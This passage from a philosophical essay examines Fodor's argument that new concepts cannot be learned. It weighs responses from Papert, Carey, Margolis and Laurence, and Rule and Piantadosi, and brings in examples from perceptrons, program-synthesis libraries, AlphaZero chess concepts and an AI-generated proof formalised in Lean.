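The editor calls the mistake that Papert saw in Chomsky and Fodor the "innatist fallacy". It means attributing to the brain what is only an abstract property of its operations. He illustrates it with Mehler's remark that eye colour may be innate, but the genes for it are not themselves coloured.

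Chomsky and Fodor denied that they had made this mistake. They said that the machine did have the concept CONNECTED, because it applied it to all and only the connected figures, and not by luck. Noticing this might take someone as clever as Euler, they said, but a system can have concepts that are hard for psychologists to detect. Papert agreed that the machine had the concept, but said that it was built entirely out of local concepts and that you would not find CONNECTED anywhere in the machine's "genome".

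Papert's rejoinder attacked premise (4). Chomsky called it irrelevant, since the concepts available to a system may have many interconnections that are hard to discover. Fodor likewise said that whether one can define a concept is a separate question from whether the device has it. But the rejoinder is relevant to (4), because Fodor's evidence for (4) was largely that people had looked for definitions without success, and Euler's theorem shows how hard a definition can be to find.

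Learning to count blobs does not show that the perceptron gained expressive power, because training changes only its weights. The detectors stay the same, so the range of things the machine could compute under *some* setting of the weights is fixed before training begins. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, describes Fodor's side as measuring expressive power by what a learner could in principle build from its primitives. By that measure, Fodor is right, since some setting of the weights always allowed the machine to count the blobs.

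Chomsky and Fodor's evidence that the machine had the concept was that it sorted figures correctly, but it doesn't do this before training. If all the weights start at zero, the sum is zero for every figure, and the machine gives the same answer for one blob as for twenty. By their own test, it acquired the concept during training. If they say instead that the machine has a concept whenever some setting of the weights would produce it, then it also has every other concept the weights could produce, including those that nobody will ever train it to use, and "it had the concept all along" means little more than "it was able to learn the concept".

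There is also some doubt about whether a perceptron has *concepts* at all, in the sense of representations that can combine in thoughts. Divide the retina into three regions, A, B and C. A perceptron can learn whether A contains more black pixels than C, by giving each pixel in A a weight of +1 and each pixel in C a weight of −1, and it can learn whether B contains more than C in the same way. Yet Minsky and Papert prove that, if there is any limit on how many pixels a detector may cover, a perceptron with a large enough retina cannot decide whether both are true at once. Anyone with a language of thought can join the two thoughts with AND. (A second layer of units removes this limitation.) So Papert could not use the perceptron to show that a learner can acquire a new concept, nor could Fodor use it to show that the learner must have had the concept already.

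### Monod's compromise

Monod accepted part of each side's position. According to the editor's comments on Papert's talk, Monod's reply to Fodor favoured what Cellérier had called a "division of labor". The child would start with innate elements that are not specific to any one skill, and would construct more complex structures from them as it developed. Monod also thought that the genes determine the order of this construction, which Piaget denied.

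Monod's view is compatible with premises (1) to (3), but it conflicts with (4) and with the idea that a newborn has a huge stock of ready-made concepts. If the child constructs new concepts by combining old ones, they are complex concepts and add no expressive power. If a genetic programme adds something at each stage, that is maturation. Piaget can still call the process construction, but it either adds no expressive power or adds it on a schedule set by the genes, neither of which he wanted.

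Cellérier's own version compared the child's learning to climbing a hill. The child moves through a space of possible grammars in small steps, keeping the changes that are improvements. Piattelli-Palmarini objects that such a climber can get stuck on a minor peak and needs some way to measure its height. As an answer to Fodor, the theory has a simpler problem, which is that the child explores the space of grammars without enlarging it.

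Chomsky and Fodor rejected the compromise. They held that development does not enrich the mind, and that experience selects among highly specific devices that are already there. The editor's introduction to Chomsky's chapter supports this with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on kittens. Within hours of birth, some cells in a kitten's visual system respond to horizontal lines and others to vertical ones. If a kitten grows up in a cylinder painted only with vertical stripes, the cells for horizontal lines stop working, sometimes permanently. Experience here removes an ability without adding one. But a detector for horizontal lines is the kind of general-purpose element that Monod accepted as innate, so the experiments don't show that anything like MULTIPLICATION is there from birth.

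### Putnam and the rules of use

Putnam began his paper, chapter 14, by admiring the "sense of great intellectual power" that comes from reading Chomsky, but then said the "individual arguments are not good". The New York Review of Books, which quotes these remarks, expected many careful readers to be unsure who won the exchange that followed.

His criticism was close to Papert's. The most relevant part of Fodor's reply, in chapter 16, concerns the suggestion that learning a concept might be learning something other than what it means, such as rules for using it. This would undermine both (1) and (3), since the learner would no longer need a hypothesis with the same meaning as the new concept. Fodor answered that the same argument applies to the rules. If you have to guess them and confirm your guess, you must already be able to represent them, so they don't come from learning either.

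That works only if the learner has to *state* the rules. One rule for using ALL is that if all the cards are red, you may conclude of any card that it is red. A child who lacks ALL would need something like ALL to state this rule, because the rule is about any card whatever. To follow the rule, the child only has to go from "all the cards are red" to "this one is red" when there is a card in front of it, and practice might produce that habit. The child must also learn a second rule, for when it may conclude that all the cards are red. But people do pick up some rules without being able to state them. Most cyclists steer briefly to the left to begin a right turn, and few could tell you so. Fodor's reply to Putnam therefore assumes premise (1) and can't be used to defend it.

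Putnam later also objected that it is absurd to think people are born with concepts like MACROECONOMIC. *Two shortish perusables* (2015), a blog post defending Fodor, calls this an argument from incredulity. It is one, but an incredible conclusion is still a reason to doubt the premises, even though it doesn't show which of them is false. The obvious candidate is (4), which the argument about expressive power doesn't need.

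Putnam closed his exchange with Chomsky and Fodor in chapter 17. He wrote that if someone has the geography of the White Mountains in mind, their brain must represent it somehow, but it doesn't follow that this geography is a description of their brain. This is a fair challenge to Chomsky, who had said at the meeting that his theory of grammar was about the brain, at an abstract level. It is less of a problem for Fodor's main argument, which starts from what a learner needs to form a hypothesis rather than from how other people describe what the learner knows. But it does apply to Fodor's answer to Papert, in which he credited the perceptron with the concept CONNECTED because someone who knows Euler's theorem can describe its behaviour that way.

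## Do people and machines learn new concepts?

When people say that someone has learned a new concept, they may mean that the person can now think something that no combination of their old concepts could express. That would be a gain in expressive power, which Fodor said learning can't provide. They may also mean that the person has begun to use a concept they could have put together earlier but never had, like the card player who first thinks of "red and not square" on the fortieth card. Or they may mean that the person got the concept from experience without stating and testing a hypothesis. Learning without hypothesis testing could have either of the first two results, so an example of it doesn't by itself show that anyone gained expressive power.

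### Learning to count

Shortly after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" and go through the motions of counting. They take another year and a half to two years to learn how counting gives the number of things. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) presents this as a clear case of children building concepts more powerful than any they had before.

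According to Carey, infants can track up to three or four individual objects, with a separate mental symbol for each, and can judge roughly how large a collection is, though not well enough to tell ten from eleven. Grammar adds distinctions such as the one between "a dog" and "dogs", but none of this represents exactly seven.

At first the number words are placeholders, and the child knows only their order, as it might know the order of the alphabet. Then it learns that "one" applies to single things, while treating every other number word as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later it learns "two", then "three" and "four", by matching each word to a remembered model of a collection of that size. Finally the child notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one thing to the collection. It concludes that the same holds for the rest of the list, and so learns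 what "seven" means. Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine.

The evidence for these steps is good. Researchers have asked children to make a collection of a given size, to estimate the size of a collection they see, and to work out how many things there will be after someone adds another. A child who understands only "one" and "two" in one task understands only those two words in the others, so the difficulty lies in the number words rather than in any particular test.

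Fodor's defenders object to the last step. They argue that the child must already be able to think EACH, NEXT and ONE MORE to conclude that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. "Seven" then expresses a complex concept built from these. As Rule and Piantadosi report, the philosopher Georges Rey grants that children gain "functioning psychological expressive power", meaning they can now use the number concepts, but denies that they gain "semantic expressive power". Carey answered that possessing a concept in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Even people who think almost nothing is innate agree that a baby has the potential to end up with adult concepts.

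Carey's own description of infants supports Rey on expressive power. She says they can already match the members of two collections one to one. Once a child has memorized the list of number words, it can define a collection of seven as one whose members pair off with the words from "one" to "seven". Carey denies that children arrive at "seven" through a definition, and she may well be right, but the concept adds no expressive power as long as the definition is available. Her experiments do show a slow and difficult change in which concepts children can use.

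She makes a similar claim about fractions, arguing that a child who knows only whole numbers cannot represent division. But multiplication and ordinary logic are enough to define division. Two thirds is less than three quarters because 2 × 4 is less than 3 × 3, and one can translate any statement about comparing, adding or multiplying fractions into a statement about pairs of whole numbers in the same way. Half of the American high school students who take the SAT college entrance exam do not understand fractions, so a concept can evidently be very hard to learn without adding any expressive power.

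### Fodor stops making an exception

Fodor was uneasy about his own conclusions for some time. In 1981 he argued that nearly all word-sized concepts are innate, but added, "I am not convinced myself." He also suggested how people might still learn complex concepts. Perhaps only the part of the mind that tests hypotheses can use a new combination of concepts at first, and reasoning and memory can use it only after evidence has confirmed it.

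Fodor later gave up this exception. At the 2005 symposium that Niyogi and Snedeker moderated, he argued that to learn BACHELOR you must confirm that it applies to unmarried men. You can't confirm that without thinking about unmarried men, and if you can think about them, you already have the concept. He made the same point with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR in his 2008 book *LOT 2*. The number of complex concepts no longer mattered to him, since he thought nobody could learn any of them.

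Fodor blamed resistance to the argument on psychologists who equate having a concept with being able to sort things. He said people sort things by thinking about them, not the other way round. This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Papert thirty years earlier, when he and Chomsky credited a perceptron with the concept CONNECTED because it sorted figures correctly.

Margolis and Laurence reply with the example of a dancer learning Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight parts. She watches her classmates and corrects her mental description several times until one gap remains. She watches once more and sees that the dancers cast up just before the final turn. She is now sure of the whole sequence, although she hasn't yet run through it in her mind. She has the evidence before she has the finished concept, so her learning isn't circular.

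Fodor could answer that she was *able* to think of the sequence all along, because she knew all the steps. But by that standard, she had the concept of every dance those steps allow before her first class. The 2008 argument depends on this very generous standard for having a concept. Anyone who adopts a stricter one can agree with Margolis and Laurence that she learned something new.

They also describe learning that involves no hypothesis. Someone who sees a black swan for the first time immediately forms the concept BLACK SWAN. An attentive student will learn the concept of a valid argument when a logic teacher explains what one is. Both concepts are complex, so learning them adds no expressive power.

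Margolis and Laurence's most ambitious example is ZEBRA, which they treat as primitive. A child sees some zebras and records their shape, markings and way of moving under a new mental symbol. The child also assumes that animals of one kind share a hidden nature, and so will stop calling something a zebra on learning that it has the wrong insides or the wrong parents. From then on, zebras reliably activate the symbol. According to Fodor's own theory of meaning, this is roughly what makes a symbol mean *zebra*. Margolis and Laurence conclude that people can increase their expressive power by learning.

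Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, doubts that children's assumptions are specific enough to settle which kind a new concept refers to. A glass of milk is a sample of a liquid with a certain chemistry, and also of something that mammals produce to feed their young. If reptiles on another planet made a chemically identical liquid in a laboratory, Cain thinks it would not be milk. A child who points to the glass and thinks "that kind of stuff" has not settled which of these kinds the thought is about. A dog is likewise both a canine and an animal that people have bred for certain tasks.

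Fodor had a different objection, that the child learns a *theory* about zebras and merely acquires the concept as a result. This comes close to conceding the point. If experience with zebras provides the evidence for the theory, and the theory makes it possible to think about zebras, most people would say the child learned to think about them. Whether the child gained expressive power depends on whether it could already describe zebras in other terms. A child who has met some zebras can think of "the kind of animal those were", but could not have done so before meeting them. ZEBRA is therefore a better candidate than SEVEN for a concept that increases expressive power, provided that children can deal with Cain's problem.

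Fodor still had to explain where concepts come from if people don't learn them. In *LOT 2* he proposed that people first learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of what things of some kind are usually like. On this account, the brain then turns the stereotype into a concept by a purely biological process. He no longer thought any concepts had to be innate. This brought him closer to Molenaar, who had appealed to self-organizing neural systems in the 1986 reply.

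Margolis and Laurence point out that the proposal undermines Fodor's main argument. If all learning is hypothesis testing, and a learner must already have whatever it tests, then nobody can learn a stereotype either. If people learn stereotypes in some other way, perhaps they learn concepts that way too. The biology also explains too little, because the same stereotype can go with different concepts. People in different cultures agree closely on the best examples of basic colours but draw the boundaries between them in different places, and many people have the same stereotype for gerbils as for hamsters.

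### No expressive power left to gain

Rule and Piantadosi start from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out every computation that any machine of its type can. Some very simple systems are also universal in this sense. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of black and white squares with eight rules for working out each square's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule and Piantadosi argue that the human mind is universal too, because Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and because people can learn universal programming languages and reason about what programs in them will do. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express all of them, so neither learning nor anything else can increase its expressive power.

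Fodor could accept this, because he argued that expressive power is fixed. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that the point refutes none of his premises. They think it shows that learning a concept must be something other than gaining expressive power.

The argument has a gap, though. Turing also proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run for ever. Yet "runs for ever" is easy to define using ALL, as "after all numbers of steps, the program is still going". So a system that can compute everything computable can't necessarily define everything definable, and Fodor's question was about what a mind can state. Rule and Piantadosi could reply that thinking the words "runs for ever" is a computation, which a universal mind could carry out. But they would then need to show that a mind has a concept whenever it could imitate another mind that has it.

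Their argument from limited memory is stronger. A mind with ten primitives that can combine at most five symbols at a time can't form any of the million possible strings of six primitives. If it names two strings of three that it often uses, each name counts as one symbol, so it can join the two names to express something that would otherwise take six. It can also form other six-primitive strings that contain one of the named strings, though fewer than 8,000 of the million in all. Which new thoughts it can form depends on which combinations it has named, and experience can guide that choice.

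Fodor granted in 1975 that learning a natural language can help people in much this way. He set memory limits aside because he was interested in what a mind could express without them. Rule and Piantadosi object that no human has unlimited memory. They are right that the limits matter if the question is whether a child can think something this year that it couldn't think last year. Learning by naming combinations also resembles Piaget's account of multiplication, in which the child comes to treat its own acts of adding as units. But Piaget wanted each stage to be stronger in principle, and naming combinations doesn't achieve that.

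Rule and Piantadosi also reject the claim that most word-sized concepts have no parts. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. In the same way, DACHSHUND might consist of simple computations that are not themselves concepts, which would explain why people can't find a definition for it. Fodor's examples of failed definitions leave this possibility open. Rule and Piantadosi support it by noting that one can describe any computation as a pattern in a system like Rule 110. However, one can also describe any whole number as a sum of ones, and that doesn't show how people think of the number. They grant that their point about structure doesn't answer Fodor's 2008 argument.

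For that they rely on the idea that possession comes in degrees. Let *T* be the amount of information it takes to specify a concept, and *R* the amount that a particular learner still has to get from outside the mechanism that selects its concepts. Then:

degree of possession = *T* − *R*

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, nearly all of it must come from the typist. A program with one unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters needs only the order of the chapters, about 57 bits. One with a button for each of the 4,850 sentences needs about 52,400 bits, so it already contains 91 percent of the book's information. (They give 36,316 bits and 94 percent because they used natural logarithms for this case.) All these programs can produce the same texts.

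By this measure, what Fodor called belief fixation in the "miv" experiment counts as concept learning. A learner who finds all sixteen hypotheses equally likely needs four bits to pick out "red and round". After the learner has seen three kinds of card, two hypotheses remain and one bit is enough.

Fodor would surely have refused to call this a change in which concepts the learner has. Suppose the cards had shown instead that "miv" means green. "Red and round" would have become less likely, so on this measure the learner would possess RED AND ROUND less than before, at least during the game. Yet it could still think about red round cards as well as before. The measure seems to track how readily a concept comes to mind for a given purpose. This readiness is worth measuring and changes a great deal as children grow up, but it isn't quite what people mean by having a concept.

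Turing had noticed the same puzzle in 1950. If a learning machine's rules determine how it will react to whatever happens to it, how can the rules change? He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, those "claiming only an ephemeral validity".

### Networks and libraries

Most neural networks today have many layers of units, but their designers still usually fix the arrangement before training. Training then changes only the weights, as in Papert's perceptron, so the network can learn only functions that some setting of those weights would produce.

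The smallest example is a single unit with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *ax* + *by* is greater than a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. With *a* = *b* = 1, a threshold of 1.5 gives AND and a threshold of 0.5 gives OR. But no choice of weights and threshold makes it output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. For that, *a* and *b* would each have to be greater than *t*, and *t* would have to be at least 0 so that the output is 0 when both inputs are 0. Then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

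Adding one unit solves the problem. If the unit's output *b* is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and *b* gets a weight of −2, then *x* + *y* − 2*b* is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The larger network can compute a function that the smaller one couldn't, however it was trained.

If a system adds a unit by itself whenever training stops helping, has it gained expressive power by learning? In his abstract for the 2005 symposium, which appears in Niyogi and Snedeker, Niyogi argued that such questions have two equally good answers. If you count everything the system could compute after any possible course of growth, the total never changes. If you count only what it can compute with the units it has now, the total goes up. Niyogi thought that Fodor counted in the first way and developmental psychologists in the second, and that the choice was arbitrary. The choice is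 mathematically arbitrary, but someone who wants to predict what the system will do tomorrow has a good reason to count in the second way.

Memory raises the same issue. A machine with ten internal states can't check whether the brackets match in every text. By the tenth opening bracket, it must have repeated a state, so it can't tell the two depths of nesting apart. With an unlimited notepad and rules for using it, the machine can keep a tally of any length.

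Other systems gain no units or memory but improve by building a library. A program that writes programs finds combinations that recur in its solutions to earlier problems, names them, and uses them as building blocks. Rule and Piantadosi cite DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose such a program has ten instructions, tries shorter solutions first, and needs one that is six instructions long. It may have to try 1,111,110 candidates. If its library contains both halves of the solution, it has twelve building blocks and will succeed within 156 attempts.

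The library can also slow the search. For a solution of five instructions that uses neither named combination, the worst case rises from 111,110 attempts to 271,452. So a library helps only if later problems resemble earlier ones. It never lets the program write anything it couldn't have written before, given enough time.

### Chess and the Unique Games Conjecture

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting from AlphaZero chess concepts that seemed to go beyond what human players knew. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and showed them to four top grandmasters, who all became better at solving such positions.

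With only four players, it is hard to say how much they learned from this beyond the kinds of position they had seen. Even if they did learn new concepts, they needn't have gained expressive power, because there are only finitely many chess positions. Anyone who can describe a position could in principle pick out the positions that fall under a concept by listing them all, just as a child with three cards on the table can do without ALL. No human could use such a list during a game, so a concept that replaces it can make a large difference to how someone plays.

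A mathematical example from October 2026 is more striking, since mathematics is not finite. OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so there is probably no fast way to do it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, at first found much of the text unclear and said it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Aaronson added that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs.

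The proof of the conjecture comes with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone who defines a new construction in Lean has to build it from what the language already provides, following rules its designers fixed in advance. In Fodor's terms, any new concept in the proof is therefore complex. It can be new to every mathematician without adding to what Lean could already express.

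Other new mathematical concepts may not be like this one. A proof can pass Lean's checks only if a person or machine has written it in Lean, so a concept that Lean couldn't express would never appear among the proofs that pass.
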